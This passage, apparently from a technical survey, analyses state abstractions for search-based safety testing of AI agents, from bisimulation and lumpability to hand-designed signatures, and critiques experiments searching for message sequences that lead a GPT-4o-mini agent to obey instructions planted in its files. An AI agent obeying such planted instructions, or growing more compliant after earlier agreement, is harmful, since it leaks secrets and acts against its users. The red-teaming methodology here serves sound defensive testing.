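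Bisimulation takes into account whether the agent complies with a request, while the equivalence behind the smallest monitor does not. The original toy agent never refuses, so the two equivalences are the same for it, and the monitor's three states are safe cells.

According to Lemma 3 in Păsăreanu and colleagues' paper, if an abstraction merges only bisimilar states, the search produces a structure bisimilar to the whole system and therefore misses no reachable error. Dropping a history h loses nothing if its representative r allows all the same behaviour. If r is bisimilar to h, then ru is bisimilar to hu. The search either stores ru or drops it in favour of a representative bisimilar to it. So every history the agent can produce ends up with a bisimilar representative, provided the search eventually continues from every representative.

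Holzmann and Joshi, in *Model-Driven Software Verification*, state the same condition for SPIN, a widely used program checker. They separate *tracking*, which saves everything needed to restore a program, from *matching*, which compares only a chosen summary. They demonstrate this with noughts and crosses, playing every move on the full board but merging positions that are rotations or mirror images of each other. Merging is safe here because such positions offer the same possibilities. It cut the search from 5,510 states to 771, close to the minimum of 765, and reduced the 942 winning states to the 135 that aren't rotations or mirror images of one another.

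### Why tracking the monitor is not enough

The monitor's states are no longer safe cells for an agent that can refuse. One variant of the toy agent refuses to post outside until the user confirms that outside posts are allowed. The tester gets a fifth turn, *confirm*. The rule and its monitor stay the same, and a confirmation doesn't change the monitor's state.

The search starts in "Secret unread". The turns *public*, *inside*, *confirm* and *outside* (which the agent refuses) all leave the monitor in that state, so the search drops all four results. Only *secret* leads to a new cell, "Secret read", with the representative (secret). From there the agent again refuses to post outside, and the other turns don't change the monitor's state. After ten turns the search has nothing left to try and reports no violation.

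But (secret, confirm, outside) is a violation. The search tried *confirm* after (secret) but dropped the result as already seen. Changing the order can't fix this, because the empty history always represents "Secret unread" and (secret) always represents "Secret read". The cell must also record whether the user has confirmed. This gives four ordinary cells, and merging within them is a bisimulation.

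Holzmann and Joshi give an even smaller example. Two counters start at zero and go up together, but one wraps to zero after 2 and the other after 3. The rule is that their sum must stay even, and the abstraction stores whether the sum is even, which is exactly what the rule checks. After one step both counters are at 1 and the sum is still even, so the search treats the state as already seen and reports that the rule holds. Two steps later the counters are at 0 and 3, which breaks the rule.

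A good signature has to keep the facts that determine whether an act counts as a violation and the facts that determine whether the agent will perform it. The monitor provides the first kind, but the tester has to discover the second.

### How far away the nearest violation is

Bisimulation preserves everything that the tester could ever make happen. A tester who wants to find one violation can settle for less.

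The weaker condition that merged histories agree on whether a violation can still follow does not guarantee that a violation stays reachable. Suppose one turn leads from the start to s1, and another leads from s1 to a violation. A violation can follow from both the start and s1, so the abstraction merges them. The search then drops s1 and never takes the second turn. In the original toy agent, a violation can still follow from every harmless history, so they would all share one cell and the search would stop after four turns.

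The merged histories also have to agree on how far away the violation is. Let d(h) be the least number of further turns that lead from h to a violation. It is 0 if h is already a violation and ∞ if none can follow. Suppose that d(start) is finite and that all histories in a cell have the same d. Then the search finds a violation in any order, as long as it eventually tries every turn from every representative. The proof is an original derivation, not a published result:

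1. Suppose the archive contains a representative r with d(r) = k, where k is finite and at least 1. Let u be the first turn on a shortest route from r to a violation. Then d(ru) = k − 1.
2. The search tries u from r. If k = 1, then ru is a violation, and the monitor reports it before any matching.
3. If k is larger, the search either stores ru or drops it because its cell already has a representative r′. Since they share a cell, d(r′) = d(ru) = k − 1. The archive now contains a history that is one turn closer.
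4. The empty history is in the archive from the beginning. Repeating the argument d(start) times leads to a violation.

In the confirmation example, (secret) and (confirm) are both two turns from a violation. They aren't bisimilar, because *confirm* followed by *outside* breaks the rule only after (secret). Merging them is still safe, because the search can confirm next if it keeps (secret), or read the secret next if it keeps (confirm).

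That saves only one cell here, but it can save many more. Suppose an agent performs a forbidden act only after ten separate preparations, in any order. A bisimulation has to distinguish every subset of completed preparations, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ordinary cells. Grouping by distance gives only 11, because the distance depends only on how many preparations are missing. With 11 possible turns, trying each turn from every cell takes 121 turns instead of 11,264.

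The proof also works under the weaker condition that the search never drops a history in favour of a representative further from a violation. This explains why the tool-name signature depends on order. The history (secret) is one turn from a violation and (public) is two turns away, so the search can safely drop (public) in favour of (secret), but not the reverse.

Distance gives fewer cells than bisimulation, but it has two restrictions that bisimulation doesn't. First, if the search replaces a cell's representative, it has to try every turn again. Suppose it stores (secret), tries *secret* from it without success, and then replaces it with (confirm). The search now needs to try *secret*, but it has already marked that turn as tried. This can't happen with bisimilar histories, because each turn leads to equivalent results from both. Second, distance guarantees only that one violation stays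 reachable. A tester looking for several kinds has to keep a separate distance for each, or the search may find the nearest and miss the others.

### The hierarchy of Li, Walsh and Littman

Reinforcement learning, in which programs learn to act from rewards, has a related theory of when states can be safely merged. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) compares ways of merging states in a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of a decision problem, with states, actions, rewards and possibly random outcomes. A safety search fits this model if the tester is the decision maker, the histories are the states and the turns are the actions.

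Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out their five types, from the finest to the coarsest. Anything that satisfies one condition also satisfies those below it. In a tester's terms they are:

| Type | What merged histories must share | Is the best plan on the cells still the best? |
|---|---|---|
| φ_model | The reward of each turn and the chance that it leads to each cell | Yes |
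| φ_Qπ | The value of each turn under every way of continuing | Yes |
| φ_Q* | The value of each turn if the tester continues in the best way | Yes |
| φ_a* | The best turn and its value | Yes |
| φ_π* | The best turn | Not always |

The type φ_model corresponds to bisimulation. To place the distance condition, suppose the tester earns a reward of 1 for reaching a violation, and each turn of delay multiplies the reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1. From a harmless history h, the best the tester can achieve is

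V*(h) = γ^(d(h) − 1)

or 0 if no violation can follow. Two harmless histories have the same optimal value exactly when they have the same distance.

The distance condition therefore preserves the tester's optimal value, but it doesn't ensure that merged histories share a best turn, which φ_a* also requires. For example, the histories (secret) and (confirm) have the same value, but the best next turn is *confirm* after (secret) and *secret* after (confirm). A plan that assigns a single turn to each cell can't be best for both. The search doesn't need such a plan, because it tries every turn.

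Merging histories only because they have the same best turn, as φ_π* does, can make a violation unreachable. For example, an agent that has read a secret might refuse the first request to post outside and grant the second. The best turn is *outside* both after (secret) and after the refusal. If these two histories share a cell, the search discards the one with the refusal as already seen and never sends the second request.

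Coarser types can greatly reduce the number of states. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, describe a small grid world with two extra variables, each with n possible values, so the number of states grows with n². The number of abstract states grows only with n under φ_Q* and doesn't grow at all under φ_a*. The type φ_π* also discarded one of the two position coordinates, and using it produced a worse plan.

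Nobody knows these values in advance. Computing d(h) requires finding a shortest route from h to a violation, and establishing that d(h) = ∞ requires showing that no such route exists. A tester who knew either for the empty history would not need to search. Walsh and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for φ_Q* and φ_a*, which require solving the decision problem first. They suggest solving a sample of related problems, noting which features of the state mattered in any of them, and using only those features on new problems. A tester could do this with small simulated agents, but a feature that never mattered in the sample could still matter to the real agent.

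The distance is still a useful standard for judging an abstraction, and every known violation gives upper bounds on it. If a run breaks the rule on its seventh turn, its history after four turns is at most three turns from a violation.

### Limits on the number of turns

Most tests limit the length of a run, so whether a violation is reachable also depends on how many turns are left. A history that is three turns from a violation cannot reach it with two turns left.

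The problem arises in depth-first search, which follows each run as far as it can before going back. *Depth Bounded Explicit State Model Checking* (Udupa, Desai and Rajamani, 2016) gives an example with five states and a limit of three steps. State s1 leads to s3 directly or through s2, and s3 leads to s4 and then to s5. The search first takes the longer route, s1, s2, s3, s4, and stops at the limit. It then goes back to s1 and tries the direct step to s3, but drops s3 because it has already visited it. It never reaches s5, although the route s1, s3, s4, s5 takes only three steps.

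Even an abstraction that never merges different states can cause depth-limited depth-first search to miss a violation if its cells leave out how many turns remain. Each cell therefore has to include the number of remaining turns, which can multiply the number of cells by about 20 when the limit is 20 turns.

Udupa and colleagues get the same guarantee with less memory. They store the smallest depth at which the search has reached each state, and explore the state again whenever the search reaches it at a smaller depth. They prove that this covers exactly the states within the depth limit. In practice the search explored the same states many times, so they also worked out how much smaller the new depth must be before another visit could reveal anything new.

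Breadth-first search avoids the problem because it first reaches each cell by a shortest route. Udupa and colleagues explain that program checkers rarely use it because it keeps too many full states in memory. Agent testers have another reason to search depth-first, which is that continuing a live run avoids restoring a snapshot.

The search can safely drop a history if its representative is at least as close to a violation and has at least as many turns left. Go-Explore's rule of replacing a representative with a shorter history satisfies the condition on turns, and it is safe if the cell contains only bisimilar histories. If the cell also contains histories that are further from a violation, the replacement can still drop the history with the secret read.

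## Random agents and limited budgets

The guarantees so far assumed an agent that always responds to a turn in the same way, so the search had to try each turn only once from each representative. A real agent may refuse a request 98 times out of 100 and comply the other two. The tester learns very little from one refusal, and needs 149 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the agent comply at least once. Few budgets allow that many tries of every turn from every cell. With a random agent, the tester needs to know how likely the search is to find a violation before the budget runs out, and how the abstraction changes that probability.

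### Lumpability

For a deterministic agent, the safest abstractions were those in which each turn leads merged histories to the same cell. The version for random agents is *lumpability*, which requires that each turn leads merged histories to each cell with the same probability. For any two histories h and h′ in one cell, every turn u and every cell C:

P(next cell is C | h, u) = P(next cell is C | h′, u)

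Only these totals have to agree. The agent may word its refusals differently after h and after h′, as long as the refusals share a cell and have the same total probability after each history.

Lumpability alone is not enough. Romanello, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Lumpability-Driven Taxonomy of Strong and Weak Stochastic Bisimilarities* that putting everything into a single cell always satisfies lumpability and is useless. The monitor must also give merged histories the same verdict. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, call the two conditions together a probabilistic bisimulation. If an abstraction satisfies both, the search is equally likely to find a violation whichever history it keeps as a cell's representative.

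Suppose an agent that has read a secret agrees to post outside 30% of the time if the user has confirmed, and 1% of the time otherwise. An abstraction that ignores confirmation merges the two cases into one cell. If a tenth of the histories that reach the cell contain a confirmation, the measured rate is 3.9%, and if nine tenths do, it is 27.1%. The measured rate therefore depends on what the search did earlier as well as on the agent. This is an instance of a theorem by Kemeny and Snell, which Romanello and colleagues restate for continuous-time processes. By that theorem, the cells form a Markov chain for every starting distribution exactly when the abstraction is lumpable. In a Markov chain, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state.

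### Errors that add up over a run

Exact equality is too strict for a language model. Spork and colleagues note that an arbitrarily small change to one probability can make two equivalent states inequivalent. Two wordings of the same message will hardly ever give exactly the same probabilities, so an exactly lumpable abstraction would merge almost nothing.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, allow an error ε at each step. Merged histories must still have the same verdict, but their probabilities of moving into any given set of cells may differ by up to ε. Under the same sequence of turns, their probabilities of a violation within H steps then differ by at most

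1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ ≤ Hε

This holds because the two histories can be run side by side, with their random draws linked so that they move to the same cell as often as possible. They stay together at each step with probability at least 1 − ε, so they stay together through all H steps, and get the same verdict, with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴴ. Bian and Abate prove the result for systems without choices and explain that it extends to systems with choices if the condition holds for every choice, which here means every turn.

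With H = 50 and ε = 0.001, the simpler bound is 0.05. If one history leads to a violation with probability 0.01, the probability for a history merged with it could be anything from 0 to 0.06. The tester therefore can't use the bound to determine whether a violation of probability 0.01 survives the merge. A better proof can't improve the bound much in general. In Bian and Abate's example, one state has a chance ε of reaching the target at each step and the other can never reach it. After 50 steps, the probabilities of having reached it are 4.9% and zero. Such a merge is especially bad for a safety search because it combines an agent that occasionally commits a violation with one that never does.

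An error below 0.01 over 50 steps requires ε to be at most 0.0002. To show with 95% confidence that a single response has a probability below 0.0002, a tester needs about 15,000 tries in which it never occurs, and that covers only one history and one turn. With 100 tries, a measured rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so sampling noise hides an abstraction error below 0.01. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) gives a rule based on a similar comparison for discounted rewards, which is to refine an abstraction once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error.

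Comparing cells one at a time instead of in sets makes ε look smaller than it is. Suppose a turn can lead to 100 cells, and the probability of reaching each of the first 50 is 0.001 higher from h than from h′, while the probability of reaching each of the other 50 is 0.001 lower. The difference for any single cell is only 0.001, but the probability of reaching one of the first 50 differs by 0.05.

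The other shortcut is to merge each history with its nearest neighbour. Take 101 histories after which the agent complies 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100% of the time. Each differs from the next by only one percentage point, so a chain of small merges puts a history after which the agent never complies in the same cell as one after which it always does. Bian and Abate show that a looser definition of ε, used in other papers, permits such chains, and that the probability of reaching a target within two steps can then differ by 1. Their own condition compares every pair in a cell. A tester can save work by comparing each history only with the cell's representative, but the error between two other members can then be twice as large.

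Agents that behave similarly at first can also behave differently later. *Sound approximate and asymptotic probabilistic bisimulations for PCTL* (2021) gives the example of an urn with equal numbers of *a* and *b* balls, where each *a* drawn adds another *a*. The first draw is fair, but the bias grows as more *a* balls are drawn. An agent that becomes more willing each time it agrees to something would behave like this, and comparing single turns at the start of a run would miss the change.

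The bound soon approaches 1 as runs get longer. Spork and colleagues give an example of three states that are within ε of one another but, with no limit on run length, reach the target with probabilities 0, ½ and 1. They also state a better bound, ε times the expected number of steps until the run either reaches the target or can no longer do so. If that takes eight steps on average, ε = 0.001 gives a bound of 0.008, even if the limit is 50 steps. But this bound requires a separate label for states that cannot reach the target, and a tester rarely knows before a run ends that no violation can follow.

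These bounds all describe the worst case, so a merge with a large ε may still be harmless. Bian and Abate give an example of two states that fail their condition for every ε below ½ but produce the same label sequences with the same probabilities.

### A guarantee that costs nothing

Some search methods come with a proof that they find every possible violation eventually. Almost any search can have this guarantee, whatever its abstraction. It needs three assumptions:

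- On every try, the search restarts from the empty history with probability at least σ.
- After restoring a history, it continues to the end of the run, even through cells it has already visited.
- It chooses each turn with probability at least q at every step.

Suppose a violation needs k particular turns, and the agent gives the necessary responses to them with probability ρ. Each try then finds the violation with probability at least

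δ = σ · qᵏ · ρ

The probability of missing it in n tries is at most (1 − δ)ⁿ, which tends to zero. This argument doesn't use the abstraction, so the result holds even if all histories share one cell. With σ = 0.01, q = 0.1, k = 6 and ρ = 1, δ is one in 100 million. Plain random restarts give the same guarantee faster, because this search restarts on only one try in a hundred.

The assumptions can still fail in practice. The search in the previous section took one turn at a time and never continued a history it had matched, so with some abstractions it could permanently miss a violation. A replacement rule can also remove the empty history from the archive if another history in the same cell has a higher score. Keeping the empty history outside the archive, with its own fixed chance of selection, prevents this.

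### The cost of too many cells

A useful abstraction has to beat random restarts within the budget. The simplest case is a chain of k turns, each with b options, under these assumptions:

- Exactly one option is right at each stage, and a wrong turn ruins the attempt.
- The search picks turns uniformly, and the agent always complies.
- Each correct stage has its own cell, whose representative stays intact.
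- The archive holds N cells throughout. Each try picks one uniformly, restores it exactly and adds one turn.

A search that restarts every time has to guess all k turns in a row, which takes about bᵏ attempts on average. If it continues from cells instead, it only has to guess one turn at a time. Each try picks the furthest correct cell with probability 1/N and then the right turn with probability 1/b, so each stage takes N·b tries on average and the whole chain takes about k·N·b. The factor N comes from uniform selection and also appears in formal analyses of MAP-Elites, such as *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (Bossek and Sudholt, 2023) and *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024).

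With b = 10 and k = 6, restarting takes 1,000,000 attempts and continuing takes 60N. The two are equal near N = 16,667. Continuing is about 17 times faster than restarting with an archive of 1,000 cells, but six times slower with 100,000 cells. Counting attempts favours restarts, because each restart uses six turns and each attempt from a cell uses only one. If we count turns instead, the two methods are equal at N = 100,000.

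Random refusals make cells more useful. If the agent complies with each correct turn only half the time, a search that restarts after every failure needs six successes in a row, which takes 64 million attempts. A search with cells repeats only the failed stage, so its number of attempts doubles to 120N. The number of cells at which the two searches need equally many attempts rises to about 533,000.

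But an agent that words every reply differently also makes it easy to create far too many cells. Suppose each history gets its own cell, so that every try adds one. After n tries, the expected number of correct k-turn histories in the archive is roughly

(ln n + 0.58)ᵏ / (k! · bᵏ)

For b = 10 and k = 6, this reaches 1 only after about 6 trillion turns, compared with 6 million for restarts. The archive fills with short histories and histories that contain a wrong move, and each is as likely to be chosen next as the one history that has made progress.

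### The cost of too few cells

Merging keeps N small but can discard a history that could lead to a violation. Suppose 50 equally likely histories share a cell, and only one of them can lead to a violation, which it does in 2% of tries. If the search keeps the first history it finds, it has a 1 in 50 chance of keeping the right one. Its overall chance of finding a violation from that cell therefore can't exceed 2%, however many times it tries.

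If the search instead draws a new representative before each try, each try succeeds with probability 1/50 × 0.02 = 0.0004. Success takes about 2,500 tries on average, and the chance of succeeding within that many is 63%. The advantage is small at first, since the chance of success after ten tries is 0.40% with redrawing and 0.37% without. If the right history makes up only one in a thousand arrivals, the average with redrawing rises to 50,000 tries.

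Giving each of the 50 histories its own cell also takes 2,500 tries if these are the only cells. But suppose the merged cell is one of 100 that the search selects uniformly. With redrawing, the violation then takes 250,000 tries on average. Splitting the cell raises the total to 149 cells and reduces the average to 7,450 tries, but every other chain in the archive then takes 49% more tries. Splitting is therefore likely to be worthwhile when the tester has a reason to suspect that cell, but unlikely to be when applied to every cell at once.

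### Which representative to keep

Preferring higher-scoring representatives, as Go-Explore does, is riskier with a random agent because a high score may be luck. Among 100 equally good histories whose scores contain normally distributed noise, the highest score will be too high by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise on average. Flageat and Cully (2020) explain in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* that a lucky entry can stay in the archive permanently because better candidates found later don't match its inflated score. Averaging N measurements of each candidate reduces the noise only by a factor of √N.

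Their alternative keeps up to 50 entries in each cell. Every new entry is added, replacing a random existing one if the cell is full. To continue, the search picks a cell uniformly at random, then picks an entry within it with probability proportional to that entry's score. In tests on a standard optimisation problem and two simulated robots, this method was much more robust to noise in the features that define the cells, and it needed fewer evaluations than repeated measurement. In the example with 50 histories, 50 independently drawn entries would include the right one 64% of the time.

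Luck is a somewhat different problem for stored histories. If an agent reveals a password once in a thousand tries, the history that contains the password is still real, so it is sensible to keep it and continue the search from there. The tester only has to account for the one-in-a-thousand chance when reporting how likely the whole violation is.

A score can also keep the representative in the wrong part of a cell. Bossek and Sudholt studied a search that flips random bits in a string and groups strings by their number of ones. When each count has its own cell, the time to fill all cells grows like n² log n for strings of n bits, whatever the score. When they made the cells wider and used a score that rewards ones, each cell kept the string with the most ones. That string is the furthest from the cell below, so the search had to flip several bits at once to reach that cell. For 99 bits,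 ignoring constant factors, the number of steps rises from about 45,000 to about 400 million when each cell covers five counts. In a safety search, a score for task progress could cause the same problem if violations follow from runs that have gone wrong.

### Which cell to continue from

Perfect selection would remove the factor N and solve the six-turn chain in about 60 tries. *Monte Carlo Elites* (2021) tested rules that favour new or seldom-chosen entries, and all of them did better than uniform selection on every measure. Counting choices per cell also seemed more robust than counting them per entry. But when cells are over-merged, a per-cell count carries over from the old representative to the new one, so the new one is chosen less often just when it should be tried afresh.

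A search can also favour cells that show more progress. For one version of Montezuma's Revenge, Ecoffet and colleagues multiplied a cell's weight by 0.1 for each level it was behind the furthest level reached, and gave a bonus for holding the most keys at a location. This works when progress is easy to recognise. An agent test has no levels, and a tester who scores progress wrongly will too rarely select the cells that lead to the violation.

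*Multilevel splitting* goes further and discards every low-scoring sample. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a version that scores a population of samples, drops those below a threshold, copies the survivors, varies the copies and repeats with a higher threshold. Unlike an archive search, the method also estimates the probability of the rare event, by multiplying the surviving fractions. If a tenth survive at each of six levels, the estimate is one in a million. With a population of 1,000, this takes roughly 6,000 samples, whereas independent sampling would need a million to see one event on average.

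All this depends on a score that works for unfinished runs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the ideal score is the probability that the event will still happen. At the start of a run, this is the number the tester wants to estimate. Training a model to predict it is also hard because there are few examples of the event.

### When the restored environment differs

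The cost formulas assume that the search restores each representative exactly, but agent software often fails to do this. Dong and colleagues note that the coding agents SWE-agent and OpenHands reset a project's files but not the running process, and that the frameworks LangGraph and LangChain save only the agent's logical state, so restoring it doesn't undo the effects of commands. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested how five agent frameworks pause and resume, and found that no two behaved alike. CrewAI repeated completed actions after a restore, contrary to its documentation.

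When a LangGraph run pauses for an answer, a program can resume it from that point several times with different answers. Khan found that, in all five releases tested, the framework stored the second answer but never used it, so the second branch repeated the first. A branching search that tries ten answers this way would record ten attempts after making only one, and if the first answer was wrong, it would never find the right one from that representative.

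Parallel searches can also repeat actions. Khan found that when several processes resumed the same paused run at once, the action waiting for approval usually ran once for each process. A limit of two transfers could then appear broken because three workers had each made one. Repeated actions may also be hard to recognise. *ACRFence* (2026) found in experiments that agents made different tool calls after a restore, and that these got past checks meant to catch duplicates.

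Such errors affect each rule differently:

| Rule | Effect of inexact restoring |
|---|---|
| Keep the first representative | One faulty snapshot spoils every later try from the cell |
| Keep the shortest | Fewer steps can go wrong in a replay, but a leftover file can make a false shortcut look best |
| Keep the highest score | Errors that raise the score survive |
| Keep several, replace at random | Faulty entries eventually drop out, but so do good ones |
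| Select cells uniformly | Cells created by errors increase N and take an equal share of the tries |
| Select new or seldom-chosen cells | Cells created by errors are new, so they attract extra tries |
| Select by score | Tries concentrate on cells whose scores are wrong |

The errors also accumulate, because the search builds a long history from pieces produced after separate restores. If 1% of restores go wrong, about 6% of histories built with six restores contain at least one faulty join, and an uninterrupted run might never produce those histories.

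Instead of restoring a saved state, the search can return to the cell from a clean start. Ecoffet and colleagues did this in random versions of their games, with a learned policy that followed the sequence of cells on the old route. The policy didn't have to reproduce the old moves, and reaching any of the next ten cells on the route counted as progress. This takes more steps than loading a saved state, but it shows which discoveries depended on luck. Similarly, a search on an agent can send the turns again and accept any history that lands in the right cell. Each successful return also draws a new representative, which helps when the cell is over-merged. But if the agent complies with each of five earlier turns half the time, about 3% of attempts get back to the cell.

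## Signatures designed by hand

A tester can't know in advance how far each history is from a violation, but usually knows which tools the agent has, which files are secret and what the rule forbids. To design a signature, the tester uses this knowledge to choose features of the history and writes code to compute them. The search then puts two histories in the same cell if all their features agree. This needs no training data or access to the model's internals, and anyone can check afterwards why two histories matched.

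### What each feature merges and splits

A slightly richer toy agent shows how the common features fail. It has four tools: `read` takes a file name, `post` takes a destination inside or outside the company, and `open` and `close` control the outside channel, which starts closed. The user can *confirm* that outside posts are allowed. The agent complies with every request except an outside post, which it makes only if the channel is open and the user has confirmed at some point. A violation is still an outside post after a secret read. None of the histories in the table contains a violation, because the search reports violations before it matches anything.

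| Feature | Two histories it wrongly merges | Two histories it needlessly splits |
|---|---|---|
| Set of tools called | (*secret*, *close*, *open*) and (*secret*, *open*, *close*): the channel is open only after the first | (*public*) and (*public*, *inside*): an inside post changes nothing |
| Order of tools called | (*public*) and (*secret*): both are a single call to `read` | (*public*, *open*) and (*open*, *public*): both leave the agent in the same position |
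| Arguments in buckets, such as a file's folder | Reading the canteen menu and reading the secret salary list, if one folder holds both | Reading two public files from different folders |
| Source and sensitivity of the data requested | A secret read that worked and one that failed because the login had expired | Reading a public page from the company's site and one from an outside site, if the agent ignores instructions in pages |
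| Outcomes and refusals | (*secret*, *confirm*) and (*secret*, "thanks"): the second message leads to no tool call in either | A read that worked at once and one that worked on the second attempt |
| Last three user messages | (*secret*, *confirm*, *public*, *inside*, *public*) and (*secret*, *inside*, *public*, *inside*, *public*): the confirmation is too far back | "Please read the menu" and "Read the menu, please" |
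| Monitor state | (*secret*) and (*secret*, *confirm*): only the second has the user's permission | (*public*) and (*secret*) in a two-turn run: the channel is closed, so no violation can follow in the one turn left |

The rows run roughly from coarse to fine, but only the first two are nested, since histories with the same order of tools always have the same set. The second row is much finer than the first. With ten tools, six calls can occur in a million different orders but produce only 847 different sets of tools. The monitor state has the fewest values and comes last only because it needs an exact rule.

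Most signatures combine several features. Two histories share a cell only if they match on every feature, so adding a feature can remove wrong merges but never create one. For the same reason, it cannot remove a needless split. A signature with many features therefore tends to produce many cells, and a search needs more computation as the number of cells grows.

A signature that combines many features can still omit an important one. Replacing the confirmation with "thanks" in the history (*secret*, *confirm*, *public*, *inside*, *public*) changes none of the seven features in the table, so a signature that combines all seven merges a history that has the user's permission with one that doesn't. A much better signature would use three yes-or-no facts: whether the agent has read a secret, whether the channel is open and whether the user has confirmed. These give eight ordinary cells, and merging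 histories within each cell is a bisimulation if tools never fail and runs have no turn limit. By comparison, the order of tools alone gives 5,461 cells for histories of up to six calls, but it doesn't show whether the user has confirmed.

For a real agent, the tester has to find out which facts play this role. Developers write some, such as a requirement to confirm before paying, into the agent's instructions or its tools' code. Others, such as a growing willingness to comply after agreeing to similar requests, come from the model's training, and nobody has written them down.

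Buckets also work better when their boundaries follow the rule being tested. Suppose an agent may send at most $10,000 in total, and the signature puts totals from $5,000 to $10,000 in one bucket. A further transfer of $2,000 breaks the limit if the agent has already sent $9,000 but not if it has sent $6,000. The tester therefore needs finer buckets close to the limit, even though equal-sized ones are easy to write. Similarly, for a rule about secret files, the tester needs a bucket for secret files, wherever the company stores them.

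### The precedent in software testing

Software testers have faced the same choice in *fuzzing*, which runs a program on many altered inputs and keeps those that make it do something new. The widely used fuzzer AFL counts how often the program jumps from one block of code to another and groups the counts into ranges such as 4–7 and 8–15, so a loop that runs five times matches one that runs six times.

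This works badly when progress depends on data. In a maze game, the same few lines of code handle every square, so once they have run, the fuzzer detects nothing new however far the player gets. *IJON* (Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, 2020) lets a human analyst add a short annotation to the program, often a single line, that reports something like the player's coordinates. The fuzzer treats new coordinates as progress. With such annotations, it solved mazes and played through levels of Super Mario Bros. Recording that the user has confirmed is a similar annotation for an agent, because the tester adds the one piece of state that the tool calls don't show.

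*Be Sensitive and Collaborative* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2019) compared fuzzers that differed in how finely they measured coverage. No measure, however fine, was best on every program, and each led to bugs that the others missed. Fuzzers with different measures did better when they worked together. This suggests that a tester who can't choose between two signatures should split the budget between them.

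### Tool names against a fuller signature

Bhatt and colleagues directly compared signatures on an agent that ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024, and had tools for files, shell commands, email and the web. They searched for message sequences that led the agent to follow instructions planted in its files.

The first problem was that a signature based on tool calls put 96% of the harmful intents tested into a single cell for refusals. Treating these refusals as equivalent causes the search to miss violations if some refused requests make the next request more likely to succeed.

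Their fuller signature adds the arguments, the outputs and the last three messages:

σ = hash( tools ‖ arguments ‖ hash(last three messages) ‖ outputs )

The symbol ‖ joins pieces of text, and a hash turns text into a short code that almost always changes if any character changes. Bhatt and colleagues describe the message part as the user's intent, but such a hash depends on the exact wording. "Delete the file" and "Please delete the file" get different cells even if the agent refuses both in the same way. The fuller signature therefore replaces one cell for nearly all refusals with a separate cell for nearly every new wording. A feature between these extremes would record which action the agent refused, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

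The team ran each signature five times for 90 seconds, with a different random seed each time. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices. An alert means that a run triggered one of the team's rules:

| Signature | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | Seed 789 | Seed 1337 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Full | 16 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4.6 |

The tool-name signature produces 1.8 ± 1.3 alerts and the full signature 4.6 ± 6.0 (mean ± standard deviation). The difference comes entirely from seed 42. Both signatures average 1.75 alerts when that seed is excluded.

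The five pairs give little evidence of a difference between the signatures. The gaps between the two counts are 14, 0, 0, 1 and −1, which total 14. If the signature made no difference, each gap would be equally likely to favour either one. Six of the eight ways to assign signs to the three nonzero gaps give a total of at least 14 in one direction or the other, so chance alone would produce a total this large three times in four. If the true means and spreads are close to those measured, a tester would need roughly 40 runs of each signature for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

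Bhatt and colleagues suggest that averages settle after three or four seeds, but note that they checked only one order. In that order, the running average for the full signature is 16, 8, 5.7, 5.3 and 4.6, which seems to level off. In reverse order it is 2, 3, 2.3, 1.75 and 4.6, so a tester who stopped after four seeds would have reported 1.75 and missed the run that changes the result.

Fixing the seed doesn't make a run repeatable either. In another experiment, a 60-second search with tool names and seed 42 raised 14 alerts, although the 90-second search with the same signature and seed had raised only two. The model's output was sampled at temperature 0.7, and the search's seed probably didn't control that randomness. One good result is therefore no reason to reuse a seed, and the paper's advice to pay attention to "seed selection" is better read as advice to repeat every run.

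### Alerts and verified violations

Most of the alerts were also false. Bhatt and colleagues counted an alert as real only if an untrusted source contained planted instructions, a dangerous operation followed immediately, and the operation succeeded. They report that 70–90% of alerts failed this test, although the share in individual runs ranged from 40% to 100%. The test may be too strict, because it would reject an alert if the agent did something harmless between reading a planted instruction and obeying it.

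Their ledger of runs includes a 90-second run of the full signature with seed 42, the seed where it led in alerts. That run produced 16 alerts, none of which they verified. The corresponding run with tool names also had no verified violations.

The paper nevertheless concludes that simple signatures work better than richer ones. That conclusion rests on a single 150-second run with tool names as the signature and seed 42, in which the team verified six violations. Unlike the five-seed comparison, the run had a guard, a filter that blocks messages and tool outputs containing suspicious phrases. A summary table gives zero verified violations for two richer signatures, but the ledger lists no guarded 150-second run of either one. The difference could therefore be due to the guard, the longer run or chance.

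This run seems to have been unusual. It made 411 tool calls, while another guarded 150-second run with seed 42 made 16 and led to no verified violation. The six violations were of three types, but the team later ran guarded searches with up to 100 seeds and found only one type. There is too little data to tell which signature is better, but the data support the paper's other conclusion, that results varied more between runs than between signatures.

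The same variation affects the paper's finding on rewards. When the team gave the search extra points for signs of a real attack, alerts with the full signature fell from 16 to 1, which they call a 94% collapse. Both runs used seed 42. Without the reward, the other four seeds gave 0, 1, 4 and 2 alerts, so a result of 1 is ordinary.

Repeating the search helped up to a point. Without the guard, about 20 searches with different seeds found four types of violation. Running 100 searches raised the number of verified violations to 54 but found no new types, so counting only violations would make the extra 80 searches seem worthwhile.

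### Grids that describe the prompt

*T-MAP* divides prompts into 64 cells, each combining one of eight risk categories, such as data leakage, with one of eight attack styles, such as role-play. A prompt that the agent refuses can therefore share a cell with one that leads to ten tool calls.

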